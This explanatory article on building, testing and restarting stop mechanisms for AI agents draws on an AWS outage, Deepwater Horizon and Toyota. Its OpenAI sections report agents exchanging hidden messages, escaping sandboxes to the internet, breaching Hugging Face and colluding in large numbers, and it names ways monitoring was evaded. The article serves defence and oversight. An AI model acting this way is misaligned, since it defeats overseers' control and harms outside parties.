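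A single good heartbeat shouldn't be enough to restart an agent. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, health checks on working servers alternated between passing and failing during an outage in October 2025. The system removed servers after a failure and returned them after the next success, and this alternation overloaded the health checks. A gate that waits for six good heartbeats in a row before letting the agent resume is much less likely to open and close repeatedly.

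According to The Insider, OpenAI's Control Room uses both kinds of return, with a latched stop for terminated jobs and automatic return after an outage of the service itself. This division is sensible as long as the list of terminated jobs survives the outage.

### The restart procedure

Suppose that at 2:20 a.m. the monitor orders a latched stop, because the agent is refunding orders nobody placed. The shop should restart in this order:

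| Step | Who may authorize it | What shows that it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the stop | Engineer on call | The payment company is receiving no new refunds |
| 2. Preserve the records | Engineer on call | Copies exist in storage that nobody can edit |
| 3. Find the cause | Head of security | The explanation covers every bad refund |
| 4. Repair and test the signal path | Head of security | The gate closes when an engineer silences the monitor |
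| 5. Reconcile unconfirmed actions | Finance manager | The shop knows whether each payment went through |
| 6. Cancel old approvals and leases | Engineer responsible for the gate | The gate refuses one of the old ones |
| 7. Issue new credentials | Head of security | The old credentials no longer work |
| 8. Restart a few agents with reduced rights | Owner and head of security together | The trial ends without a bad refund |
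| 9. Widen in stages | Owner and head of security together | Each stage passes the same test as the trial |

One person may hold several of these roles on a small team, but a restart should need two people. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, since a mistaken stop usually does little harm. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

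Software shouldn't be able to approve a restart. The status protocol is less strict, because its "operator" can be a program acting for a person. In its design for agents that watch other agents, a coordinating agent reports with operator authority. Equal authority is enough to lift a quarantine, so that agent could apparently lift one that a human set. Anyone who adapts the protocol for a restart gate should rank people above programs.

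#### Confirming the stop and keeping the evidence

The engineer should check the payment company's records, not just the gate's own record that it has closed, and wait until every cached permission has expired. With one-minute payment passes and five seconds for actions already under way, no new refund should appear more than 65 seconds after the gate closes. If one does, the agent has a route around the gate. An automatic shutdown can also fail, as OpenAI's did in September, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

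Engineers should copy the records before repairing anything, because restarting a program wipes its memory and rebuilding a server wipes its disk. OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September recommend keeping transcripts of agents' work in write-once storage, which accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

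#### Finding the cause before restarting

OpenAI's first restart in July shows the risk of repairing only the visible damage before resuming. Agents in training and testing had misused an internal service that supplies software packages, leaving messages for each other there and using it to reach the internet. On 4 July their activity crashed the service. The security team blocked one known attack route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also cleared the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

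By 8 July, the day the rebuild was complete, agents had set up a new way to exchange messages and were back on the internet. Within four days they were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Another team at OpenAI had seen some of the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant this was.

The repair dealt with the crash and one attack route, but what the agents had been doing on the service remained unexplained. Before a restart, reviewers should therefore check whether the explanation accounts for everything people observed, and ask other teams what they have seen. If nobody can find the cause, the people approving the restart should allow it only with limits tight enough that they could tolerate the same fault again, and should record that the cause is unknown.

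#### Testing the signal path

Once engineers have repaired the monitor, they should test the whole path from a bad refund to a closed gate. Replaying the recorded incident is a good first test. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, its expanded monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

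That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting those same kinds of behaviour. The shop should therefore replay the fraudulent email and then try reworded versions of the same request.

OpenAI used a similar replay in July before it redeployed a model that works for long periods without supervision. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's earlier misaligned actions, and reviewers judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. Classifying misses by severity is useful because a monitor that misses one action in ten may be acceptable if the missed actions are trivial but unacceptable if they are payments.

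### Why queued work must not simply be replayed

By 8:00, the refund agent's queue may hold 60 requests from before the stop. Sending them all to the payment company would be a mistake, because the fraudulent email produced some, the company may already have paid others, and staff may have settled a few by telephone overnight. The gate should discard the queue, and the agent should start again from the customers' original complaints, under the current rules.

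Payments that the gate sent but couldn't confirm need a separate check. The finance manager asks the bank and the payment company about each of the three on the gate's saved list. If the $40 refund went through, the shop records it as paid. If the payment company confirms that it rejected the $25 refund, that claim can go back to the agent. If the bank can't yet say what happened to the $400, that claim has to wait. A missing record doesn't prove that a payment failed, because the request may still be in transit.

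#### An identifier for each operation

The company that receives a payment request can prevent a second payment if each intended payment has its own identifier, which engineers often call an idempotency key. It works like this:

1. The gate creates an identifier for the claim, such as "refund, order 7731, kettle", and saves it.
2. It sends the $40 refund with that identifier.
3. The payment company records the identifier and makes the payment, but the connection breaks before its reply reaches the gate.
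4. After the restart, the gate sends the request again with the same identifier.
5. The payment company finds the identifier in its records and returns the earlier result without paying again.

The payment company must check and record the identifier in one indivisible step, as the gate does with the nightly limit on refunds. It should also reject a request that reuses an identifier with a different amount.

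The gate has to create the identifier, because a restarted model may describe the same refund differently or ask for $38 instead of $40. If the identifier is a new random number for each attempt, the payment company will treat the second attempt as a new refund. But an identifier based only on the order number would block an honest claim for a second broken item in the same order.

The identifier also has to outlast the run. SoundGate, Khan's gate, refuses duplicates within one run, so a restart under a new run name could let the same refund through again. Some frameworks repeat completed actions when they resume. Payment companies may delete identifiers after a set time, sometimes as little as 24 hours. A stop over a long weekend can last longer than that, so the gate should keep its own permanent list of identifiers and look up the outcome of any old request before sending it again.

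### Old approvals, leases and credentials

A check made before a stop may no longer be valid afterwards. Amazon's October 2025 outage began with this kind of fault. A program that updates network addresses checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. During the long delays that followed, another program applied a newer plan. The first program then overwrote that plan with its old one without checking again. A clean-up process deleted the old plan, which removed every address for a major database service.

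A manager's approval from 1:55 a.m. can cause the same problem at 8:30. The shop should cancel every approval and lease issued before the restart and raise the lowest fencing number the gate accepts, so that a program that resumes late can't use an old approval or lease. Managers can then reapprove the legitimate claims.

The head of security then issues new credentials and tries the old ones to confirm they fail. The service that issues credentials and anything that replaces machines when credentials expire must be working before the agents restart. In the Amazon outage, credentials expired on machines running Redshift, a data-analysis service. Automatic software tried to replace those machines but couldn't start new ones, and the affected systems stayed unavailable. AWS finished restoring them more than 24 hours after the outage began.

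### Starting with a few agents

Suppose a company runs 200 refund agents. It might restart five of them, with a limit of $20 per refund and a person approving each one. The trial has to be long enough to reveal the fault:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − share of refunds affected)ⁿ

If the fault affects one refund in 100, a trial of 50 refunds has about a 60% chance of missing it, and a trial of 300 has about a 5% chance. The company should choose the number of refunds before the trial starts, because people who want the agents running again will be tempted to stop counting early.

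The formula works for faults that occur at random, but an attacker can wait until the company raises the limit. The trial should therefore include test refunds that imitate the attack. The company should also relax one restriction at a time. If it goes from five agents to 50 and raises the limit to $100 on the same day, it won't know which change caused a new problem.

### Emergency overrides

Sometimes waiting for the full procedure would do more harm than taking a limited risk. Suppose the wholesaler's gate has been closed for three days, and a supplier will stop delivering at noon unless the wholesaler pays 12 invoices totaling $85,000. The safest option is for a person to pay them without the agent. If there are too many to pay by hand, an emergency override can let some payments through while the gate stays closed to everything else.

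An override should cover only the 12 invoices, with their amounts and account numbers. It should replace only the check that has failed, such as the monitor's heartbeat. The payment limits, the duplicate check and any stop order for suspected compromise stay in force. One person requests the override and another approves it. The agent can't request one, because a compromised agent could write a convincing reason.

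The gate uses its own clock to enforce the 30-minute limit, and extending an override requires a new request. If the same people can renew an override with one click, overrides will probably become routine.

Before the override takes effect, the gate records who requested it, who approved it, the reason and the end time. It also records each payment it releases. The log must be stored where neither person can edit it. If the log store is the component that failed, the gate writes to a second store. If that write also fails, the gate blocks the override. Someone who was not involved should review each override the next working day. Frequent overrides suggest that the gate's settings are wrong or that staff have found a way to avoid the gate.

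### When every lease needs renewing at once

An otherwise safe restart can fail if too many programs come back at once, as happened in one region during Google's June 2025 outage. Amazon's October 2025 outage is a closer parallel for agents because it involved leases.

AWS rents out computers that run on its physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. A server without a lease keeps running its customers' programs but can't accept new ones. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, missing network addresses cut the management program off from a database it needed, so its checks failed and the leases gradually expired.

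The database came back at 2:25 a.m., and the management program began to set up leases again across the region. It had so many servers to handle that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The program became too overloaded to make any progress, which AWS calls "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected copies of the management program, which emptied their queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28.

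Restoring the leases took about three hours, longer than the database fault that caused the problem. A backlog of network settings then slowed another system until 10:36 a.m. Engineers began relaxing their limits on requests at 11:23 a.m., and full recovery came at 1:50 p.m. AWS has since promised to test this recovery process at scale and to limit incoming work in the network system based on queue length.

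#### An example with 2,000 agents

Suppose a company has 2,000 agents, each of which renews its lease every ten seconds. Normal operation therefore requires 200 renewals a second, and the lease server can handle 250. A new lease needs more checks and takes as much work as four renewals. An agent gives up on a request after 25 seconds and tries again.

If all the leases have expired and every agent requests a new one at once, the server has to do the work of 8,000 renewals, which takes 32 seconds. In the first 25 seconds it can grant at most 1,562 leases, so at least 438 requests expire. Those agents send new requests, and the server may waste time on the old ones. Agents that already have leases also need to renew them. If they can't, their leases expire too and they rejoin the queue.

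The company can avoid this by restarting the agents in four waves of 500, and starting each wave only when the previous one has its leases. Renewals for the running agents come first:

time for a wave = agents in the wave × 4 ÷ (250 − renewals a second by running agents)

| Wave | Agents already running | Capacity left for new leases, in renewals a second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 250 | 8 s |
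| 2 | 500 | 200 | 10 s |
| 3 | 1,000 | 150 | About 13 s |
| 4 | 1,500 | 100 | 20 s |

The restart takes about 51 seconds, and every request waits less than 25 seconds. Each wave takes longer than the one before, even when they are the same size, so starting a wave every eight seconds would bring the overload back. The last wave can't be larger than 625 agents, because that many would take the full 25 seconds. If the company grew to 2,500 agents, renewals alone would use all the server's capacity, and the company could never finish a restart.

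The lease server should also discard expired requests before doing any work on them, and agents should wait a random, increasing time before each retry. These measures help even if somebody forgets to restart the agents in waves. The times in the table are minimums for a restart that nobody needs to watch. After a suspected attack, each wave should run for hours before the next one starts.

### How OpenAI resumed its paused work

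When OpenAI discovered the full extent of the July incident, it stopped its most capable models from producing output for research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It first restored a more limited and secure way to run code. Then, according to OpenAI, staff examined each job to decide whether it was safe to resume. Some jobs restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes before they could restart. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that might have critical hacking ability, were still paused.

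OpenAI's requirements depended on the job. Jobs that ran code written by a model needed stronger isolation, and training and testing with tools needed monitoring if the model was at least as capable as one called Sol. For its largest planned training run, OpenAI wanted more evidence that the model behaved as intended, and was collecting that evidence from smaller runs and tests. The August post gives no measurable threshold for that evidence, so an outsider can't tell how close the run was to approval.

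*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a model reached the internet in September despite the upgrades made after July. A configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses caused the failure. Reviewing jobs one at a time works well for finding a job with too many permissions, but it can easily miss a fault in a service that many jobs share.

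OpenAI tested the shared systems more aggressively before the next restart by having teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents found software flaws and configuration errors that let them leave their sealed environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

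OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This doesn't prove containment, because harder routes may exist. Most of the evidence also comes from OpenAI itself. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

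Who should decide when to restart is still in dispute. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit control, argues that the nonprofit must answer for how quickly the company resumed work after the partial repair in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model advances from research to staff use or from staff use to release. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the nonprofit's board may oversee it. For a restart after a serious incident, I would make this review from outside the team compulsory, because a team that wants to resume its run is poorly placed to judge whether the cause of the incident is gone.

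## Finding the faults that keep a stop from working

Customers complain by the next morning if the refund shop's gate wrongly denies refunds, but nobody notices if the gate can no longer deny them, because on an ordinary night a working gate lets refunds through too. That fault appears only when the monitor goes silent or somebody presses the stop button, and by then it is too late to repair it.

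ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports on a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks. The survey found that 79% of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, more than the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

### Five causes of a missed stop

The watchdog may have stopped working. A gate that needs its heartbeats will then close within 25 seconds, unless the heartbeats come from a separate thread that keeps running after the watchdog's real work has stopped. But nothing monitors the timeout check inside the gate, so only a test can show that it still works.

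A watchdog can also fail just when the agent misbehaves, because the two share something:

- **Processor.** If both run on one computer, an agent stuck in a loop can take so much processor time that the watchdog barely runs.
- **Network.** A flood of requests from the agent can hold up a stop order on the same link.
- **Credentials.** If the operator's stop tool uses the agent's account at the payment company, and the company locks that account for sending too many requests, the operator can't log in to cancel the refunds still in the queue.
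- **Power.** After a power cut, the agent may be running again in 20 seconds and the watchdog only after three minutes.

Testing each part separately won't reveal these faults, because each part works by itself.

An error handler, the code that runs when something goes wrong, can turn a refusal into permission. Suppose the gate responds slowly during a busy sale and refunds start to fail. A developer changes the payment tool's error handler so that it logs a warning and carries on. Refunds work again, but the tool now pays them even when it can't reach the gate. Ordinary tests don't run the error handler because the gate is working during them. To catch this fault, testers have to make the gate time out, refuse connections and return invalid responses.

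An agent may also run outside the gate. A developer might try a new version on a laptop with a copy of the payment key, or an agent might pass a task and a key to another agent. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* warns that this second agent can keep running after the first one stops. Tests of the gate can't find these agents because their requests never reach it, but any refunds they make appear in the payment company's records. A program can compare those records with the gate's log every hour. Any refund without a matching release in the log bypassed the gate.

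Finally, the agent may be able to write the signal that the gate uses to check it. In tests, agents have got round restrictions, so the agent's account should be unable to change the heartbeat, the key that signs it, the stored stop orders, the gate's rules or the log. An engineer can check this by logging in as the agent and trying to change each one.

### The deadman system on the Deepwater Horizon

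On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutters on the wellhead on the seabed. If the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig, its automatic "deadman" system was supposed to close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well.

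The deadman had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, and either could close the ram. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), found hidden faults in both.

Some wires in the blue pod were missing or disconnected. The board believes this falsely indicated to the pod that power and communications from the rig had failed. The pod then began checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure, which drained its 27-volt battery before the day of the accident.

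In the yellow pod, the fault was in a valve that had to open before the ram could close. The valve had two electric coils so that either could open it if the other failed. Somebody had wired the valve wrongly, so the coils' magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut when both were on. But one of the pod's 9-volt batteries had probably run down too, so one coil never got the command to switch on, and the other opened the valve alone.

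The board concludes that the deadman probably worked that night, because a dead battery made up for a wiring mistake. But pressure had buckled the drill pipe and pushed it off-centre, where the ram was not designed to cut it. The blades only punctured and partly cut the pipe, and the oil kept flowing. Earlier investigations reached other conclusions about whether the deadman had worked, and the board concedes that it can't rule all of them out.

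#### Why nobody found the faults earlier

At the time, neither US regulations nor industry guidance required anyone to test the deadman. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that such systems had almost no diagnostics, so the first sign of a fault would be a failure in an emergency. Crews had to test the shear ram every week, but they could close it through a low-pressure circuit instead of the high-pressure one the deadman used. A shop with a refund agent makes the same mistake if it tests the stop button every week but never tests what happens when the heartbeats stop.

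Since the accident, US rules have required tests of the deadman, but the board points out that a test of the whole system can still hide a broken half. If a crew cuts off power and hydraulic pressure and the ram closes, at least one pod works. The other may be dead. The manufacturer's factory test avoids this by checking each of the four electronic modules in the pods separately:

1. Cut the power and communications, and confirm for 30 seconds that the deadman does not activate.
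2. Cut the hydraulic pressure as well, and confirm that the deadman activates within 15 seconds.
3. Restore everything and repeat the test, cutting the hydraulic pressure first.

According to the board, the faulty wiring could not have passed. The test is a good model for a gate because it checks for false stops as well as missed ones.

Tests can also give misleading results. During the investigation, a switch on the test equipment turned on both coils when testers meant to turn on one, and one when they meant to turn on both. Published reports therefore stated that the miswired valve worked with both coils on. Testers also missed the failing 9-volt battery until they measured it under a realistic load.

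The board had found a similar problem at BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005. Technicians tested a high-level alarm by pushing its float up with a metal rod, although the manufacturer recommended raising the liquid. The rod test hid a defect in the float, and on the day of the explosion the liquid rose and the alarm did not sound. The shop's equivalent of the rod test would be setting the gate's status to "stopped" by hand and checking that it blocks a refund. To follow the manufacturer's method, the shop would silence the monitor and check that the gate then blocks refunds.

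### The watchdog in the Toyota case

A 2005 Toyota Camry crashed into an embankment in Oklahoma in 2007, badly injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the 2013 trial, two software experts testified for Bookout and Schwarz's family that a fault in the car's computer could hold the throttle open without the watchdog detecting it.

Michael Barr led a team that studied Toyota's code for about 18 months. His *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* explains that the main processor ran 24 programs, called tasks, which were all supposed to run continuously. But the code that reset the processor's watchdog timer ran on a regular clock signal, whether or not most of the tasks were still running.

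Barr's slides list what happened when each task died, based on vehicle tests and code analysis. For 15 of the 24 tasks, no protection reacted in at least one test. The watchdog caught one task's death, and other safeguards caught the remaining eight, some of them only after the driver changed the pressure on a pedal.

The most important task, called Task X in the court papers, calculated how far to open the throttle. All five of the software's fail-safe modes also ran inside Task X, so they stopped when it did. When Task X stopped in one test, the car sped up from a set speed of 68 mph to more than 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

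The other expert, Philip Koopman, says in the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) that Toyota's two chips didn't check each other independently, because they relied on one shared converter for their input signals. He also objected to fail-safes that ran on the same processors as the calculations they checked, since a processor that has made one mistake may well make another. He recommended two computers with separate inputs that both shut down if their readings disagree. The shop's monitor should likewise read refunds from the payment company's records. If it reads them from a log that the agent writes, a fault in the agent can make the monitor wrong too.

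#### Toyota's position

Toyota denied that its cars had a safety defect, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013), it argued that many such incidents happened because drivers pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Koopman (2014) records that Toyota's lawyer suggested Bookout had done this and reached the brake too late. Toyota's software expert said the system had layers of protection. Barr agreed, but argued that there were gaps through all of them.

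The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could add punitive damages. The company said it strongly disagreed with the verdict, in a statement reproduced in Jalopnik's *Toyota Statement On Bookout Trial* (2013).

The case doesn't settle what happened in Bookout's car. Barr thought the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause, but he couldn't identify a specific defect with certainty, and restarting the car erased any evidence. Koopman had not seen the source code and relied on summaries by Barr and NASA. The evidence for the gap in the watchdog is stronger, because testers killed tasks in real cars and recorded the results. Barr said Toyota's expert had not rebutted his findings on the watchdog.

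The fail-safes seem to have discouraged Toyota from looking for software faults. One employee whose job was to investigate reports of sudden acceleration testified that he or she had not considered software as a possible cause, because the cars had fail-safes.

### How often to test

Months of normal operation may not reveal a rare fault. Koopman gave the example of a carmaker that tests its cars for a million hours. If a fault occurs once in 20 million hours of driving, that testing has only about a 5% chance of revealing it. But 400,000 cars driven for an hour a day cover 146 million hours in a year, so the fault will occur about seven times. Engineers therefore also create faults on purpose, a practice called fault injection. This was hard in Toyota's cars because testers had to modify the system to corrupt its memory. It is much easier for a gate because anyone with access can switch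 off a monitor.

Safety engineers estimate how likely a mechanism is to be broken when somebody needs it with this formula:

average probability of failure on demand = fault rate × time between tests ÷ 2

A "demand" is an occasion that calls for a stop. The division by two reflects the fact that a fault can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Suppose the shop's gate develops one hidden fault in five years, a rate of 0.2 a year:

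| Time between tests | Average probability that a stop fails |
|---|---|
| A year | 10% |
| A month | About 0.8% |
| A week | About 0.2% |
| A day | About 0.03% |

A Norwegian guideline for blowout preventers requires some of their sealing functions to fail less than once in 100 demands. With one hidden fault every five years, the shop would have to test about every 36 days to meet that standard.

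The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs are immediate. If a monthly test can't detect one fault in five, perhaps because it never tries the equivalent of the high-pressure circuit, those faults stay in place until somebody replaces the gate. If that happens after five years, they raise the probability of failure from 0.8% to almost 11%. A thorough test once a year would protect the shop slightly better than this incomplete monthly one.

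It also assumes that faults appear at a steady rate, as they roughly do in batteries and valves. Software, which doesn't wear out, mostly breaks when somebody changes it or something it depends on, such as a certificate or a network rule. The shop should therefore test after every change, and use scheduled tests to catch changes that nobody reported.

A second way to stop the agent, such as cutting off its model, helps only to the extent that the two fail independently. If each is tested yearly and has a 10% probability of failing when needed, both will be broken about 1.3% of the times a stop is needed. The figure is above 1% because both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. If one fault in ten disables both at once, such as an expired credential they share, the figure rises to about 2%.

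### A test plan for the gate

The shop can run most tests with a simulated payment company, as long as the gate has the same software and settings as the live one. A few tests should also run on the live system at a quiet hour, because the simulation may lack the network rule or key that is broken. An agent or a test program has to request about one refund a second throughout every test, because a broken gate that receives no requests would release no refunds and so pass.

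With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a 25-second timeout, the tests and their pass results are:

| Test | What the engineer does | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each signal | Blocks the heartbeats, then the log store, then the rule updates, one at a time | The gate denies refunds after 25 seconds, at once, and when its copy of the rules expires |
| Delay the heartbeat | Holds each one back by 10 seconds, then by 30 | The gate stays open at 10 seconds and closes at 30 |
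| Replay the heartbeat | Stops the monitor and resends recorded heartbeats, before and after restarting the gate | The gate closes on time and stays closed |
| Stop the watchdog | Ends the monitor's process, then freezes it in a second run | The gate closes on time in both runs, and the operator gets an alert |
| Shift the clock | Sets the gate's time of day back an hour, then suspends its computer for a minute | The timeout is still 25 seconds, and no refund goes out on waking before a new heartbeat |
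| Stop many agents | Orders a stop while all the agents are working together | No agent acts again |

Freezing the monitor is a separate test from killing it because killing a process usually closes its network connections, which the gate can detect immediately. A frozen process leaves its connections open, so the gate can detect the failure only through the timeout.

If the shop has more than one monitor or gate, the engineer should disable each in turn while the others keep running, as in the factory test of the deadman. The engineer should also drop a single heartbeat and check that the gate stays open. These tests are still necessary if the gate's logic has been formally proved, as Khan did for SoundGate, because such a proof doesn't cover the keys, clocks and network rules around the gate.

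A short run of successful tests is weak evidence that a stop is reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that a stop fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 tests under realistic conditions without a single failure. Running that many is practical only if the tests are automated.

### The stand-down drill

Agents that work together can behave in ways that tests of single agents don't reveal. For this reason, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published in November 2026, proposes a "stand-down drill". The organization tells its agents to stand down while they are working as a team, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. The article argues that agents should get no access to an organization's systems until they pass the drill, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

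Its main evidence is the July incident at OpenAI. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI points out that these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the numbers are weak evidence about ordinary business agents. The incident still shows why stopping one agent at a time may not be enough, since the rest can continue its work.

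The article describes the drill as a check that agents will "obey" an order to stop. A better drill would assume that some of them won't. For the fleet of 200 refund agents, it might go like this:

1. Engineers start all 200 agents on realistic claims, with sub-agents running, tasks passing between agents and some work scheduled for later.
2. Several of the agents are test programs that ignore stop orders and keep requesting refunds.
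3. A manager orders the stop without warning the staff on duty.
4. Engineers try the agents' old credentials on every system the agents could use.
5. Staff handle urgent claims by hand while the agents are stopped.
6. Engineers keep checking outside records until the last scheduled task should have run.

The sixth step may take a day or more. If an agent has scheduled a refund for 9:00 the next morning, the refund may still go out even if nothing happens in the first hour after the stop.

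#### What to measure

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes three conditions for passing a test of this kind. The operator must be able to revoke authority across all delegated processes, independent records must confirm the revocation, and people must be able to continue the essential work without the AI. It also defines control as the ability of people to intervene within the time the mission requires.

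For the refund shop, those conditions lead to measurements like these:

| Measurement | Where the figure comes from | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the last answered challenge to the last refund | Payment company's records | 30 seconds at most |
| Time from a stop order to the last refund | Payment company's records | 5 seconds at most |
| Agents that act after that | Records of every system the agents can use | None |
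| Refunds without a matching release by the gate | Payment company's records and the gate's log | None |
| Old credentials that still work | Engineers' attempts to use them | None |
| Stops caused by one lost heartbeat | Gate's log | None |
| Urgent claims that staff can't handle by hand | Staff's own records | None |

The 30 seconds are the 25-second timeout plus five seconds for refunds already under way. After a stop order, only the five seconds apply, because the gate checks for an order before each refund.

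The shop should judge each measured time by its slowest run. If 19 runs take 26 seconds and one takes ten minutes, the average is only 55 seconds, but the slow run is the one that would cost the shop money. The shop should also write down the pass marks before the test.

If a stop mechanism fails a test, nobody can rely on it. The operator should halt the agents, or limit them to actions that would be acceptable without a working stop, until engineers have fixed the fault and repeated the whole test.

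### What the law requires

Laws on AI mostly require that a stop exist and leave its speed and testing to the developer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article sets no maximum stopping time and doesn't require a dead man's switch.

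The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys. An agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

In the United States, members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026, which ITPro summarizes:

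| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Late July | Force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 15 September | Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents |
| AI Emergency Button Act | 24 September | Aims to keep people in control of complex AI systems |

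None of these bills is law. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill also called the AI Emergency Button Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act might matter most to people who run agents, because its standards could specify how to test a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act targets the companies that develop the models.

EU financial regulation already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest.

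The regulation also requires a yearly self-assessment that includes stress tests. In one test, the firm runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. An operator of AI agents could run the stand-down drill under a similar load, because a stop order is most likely to arrive late when the agents are flooding the network with requests.
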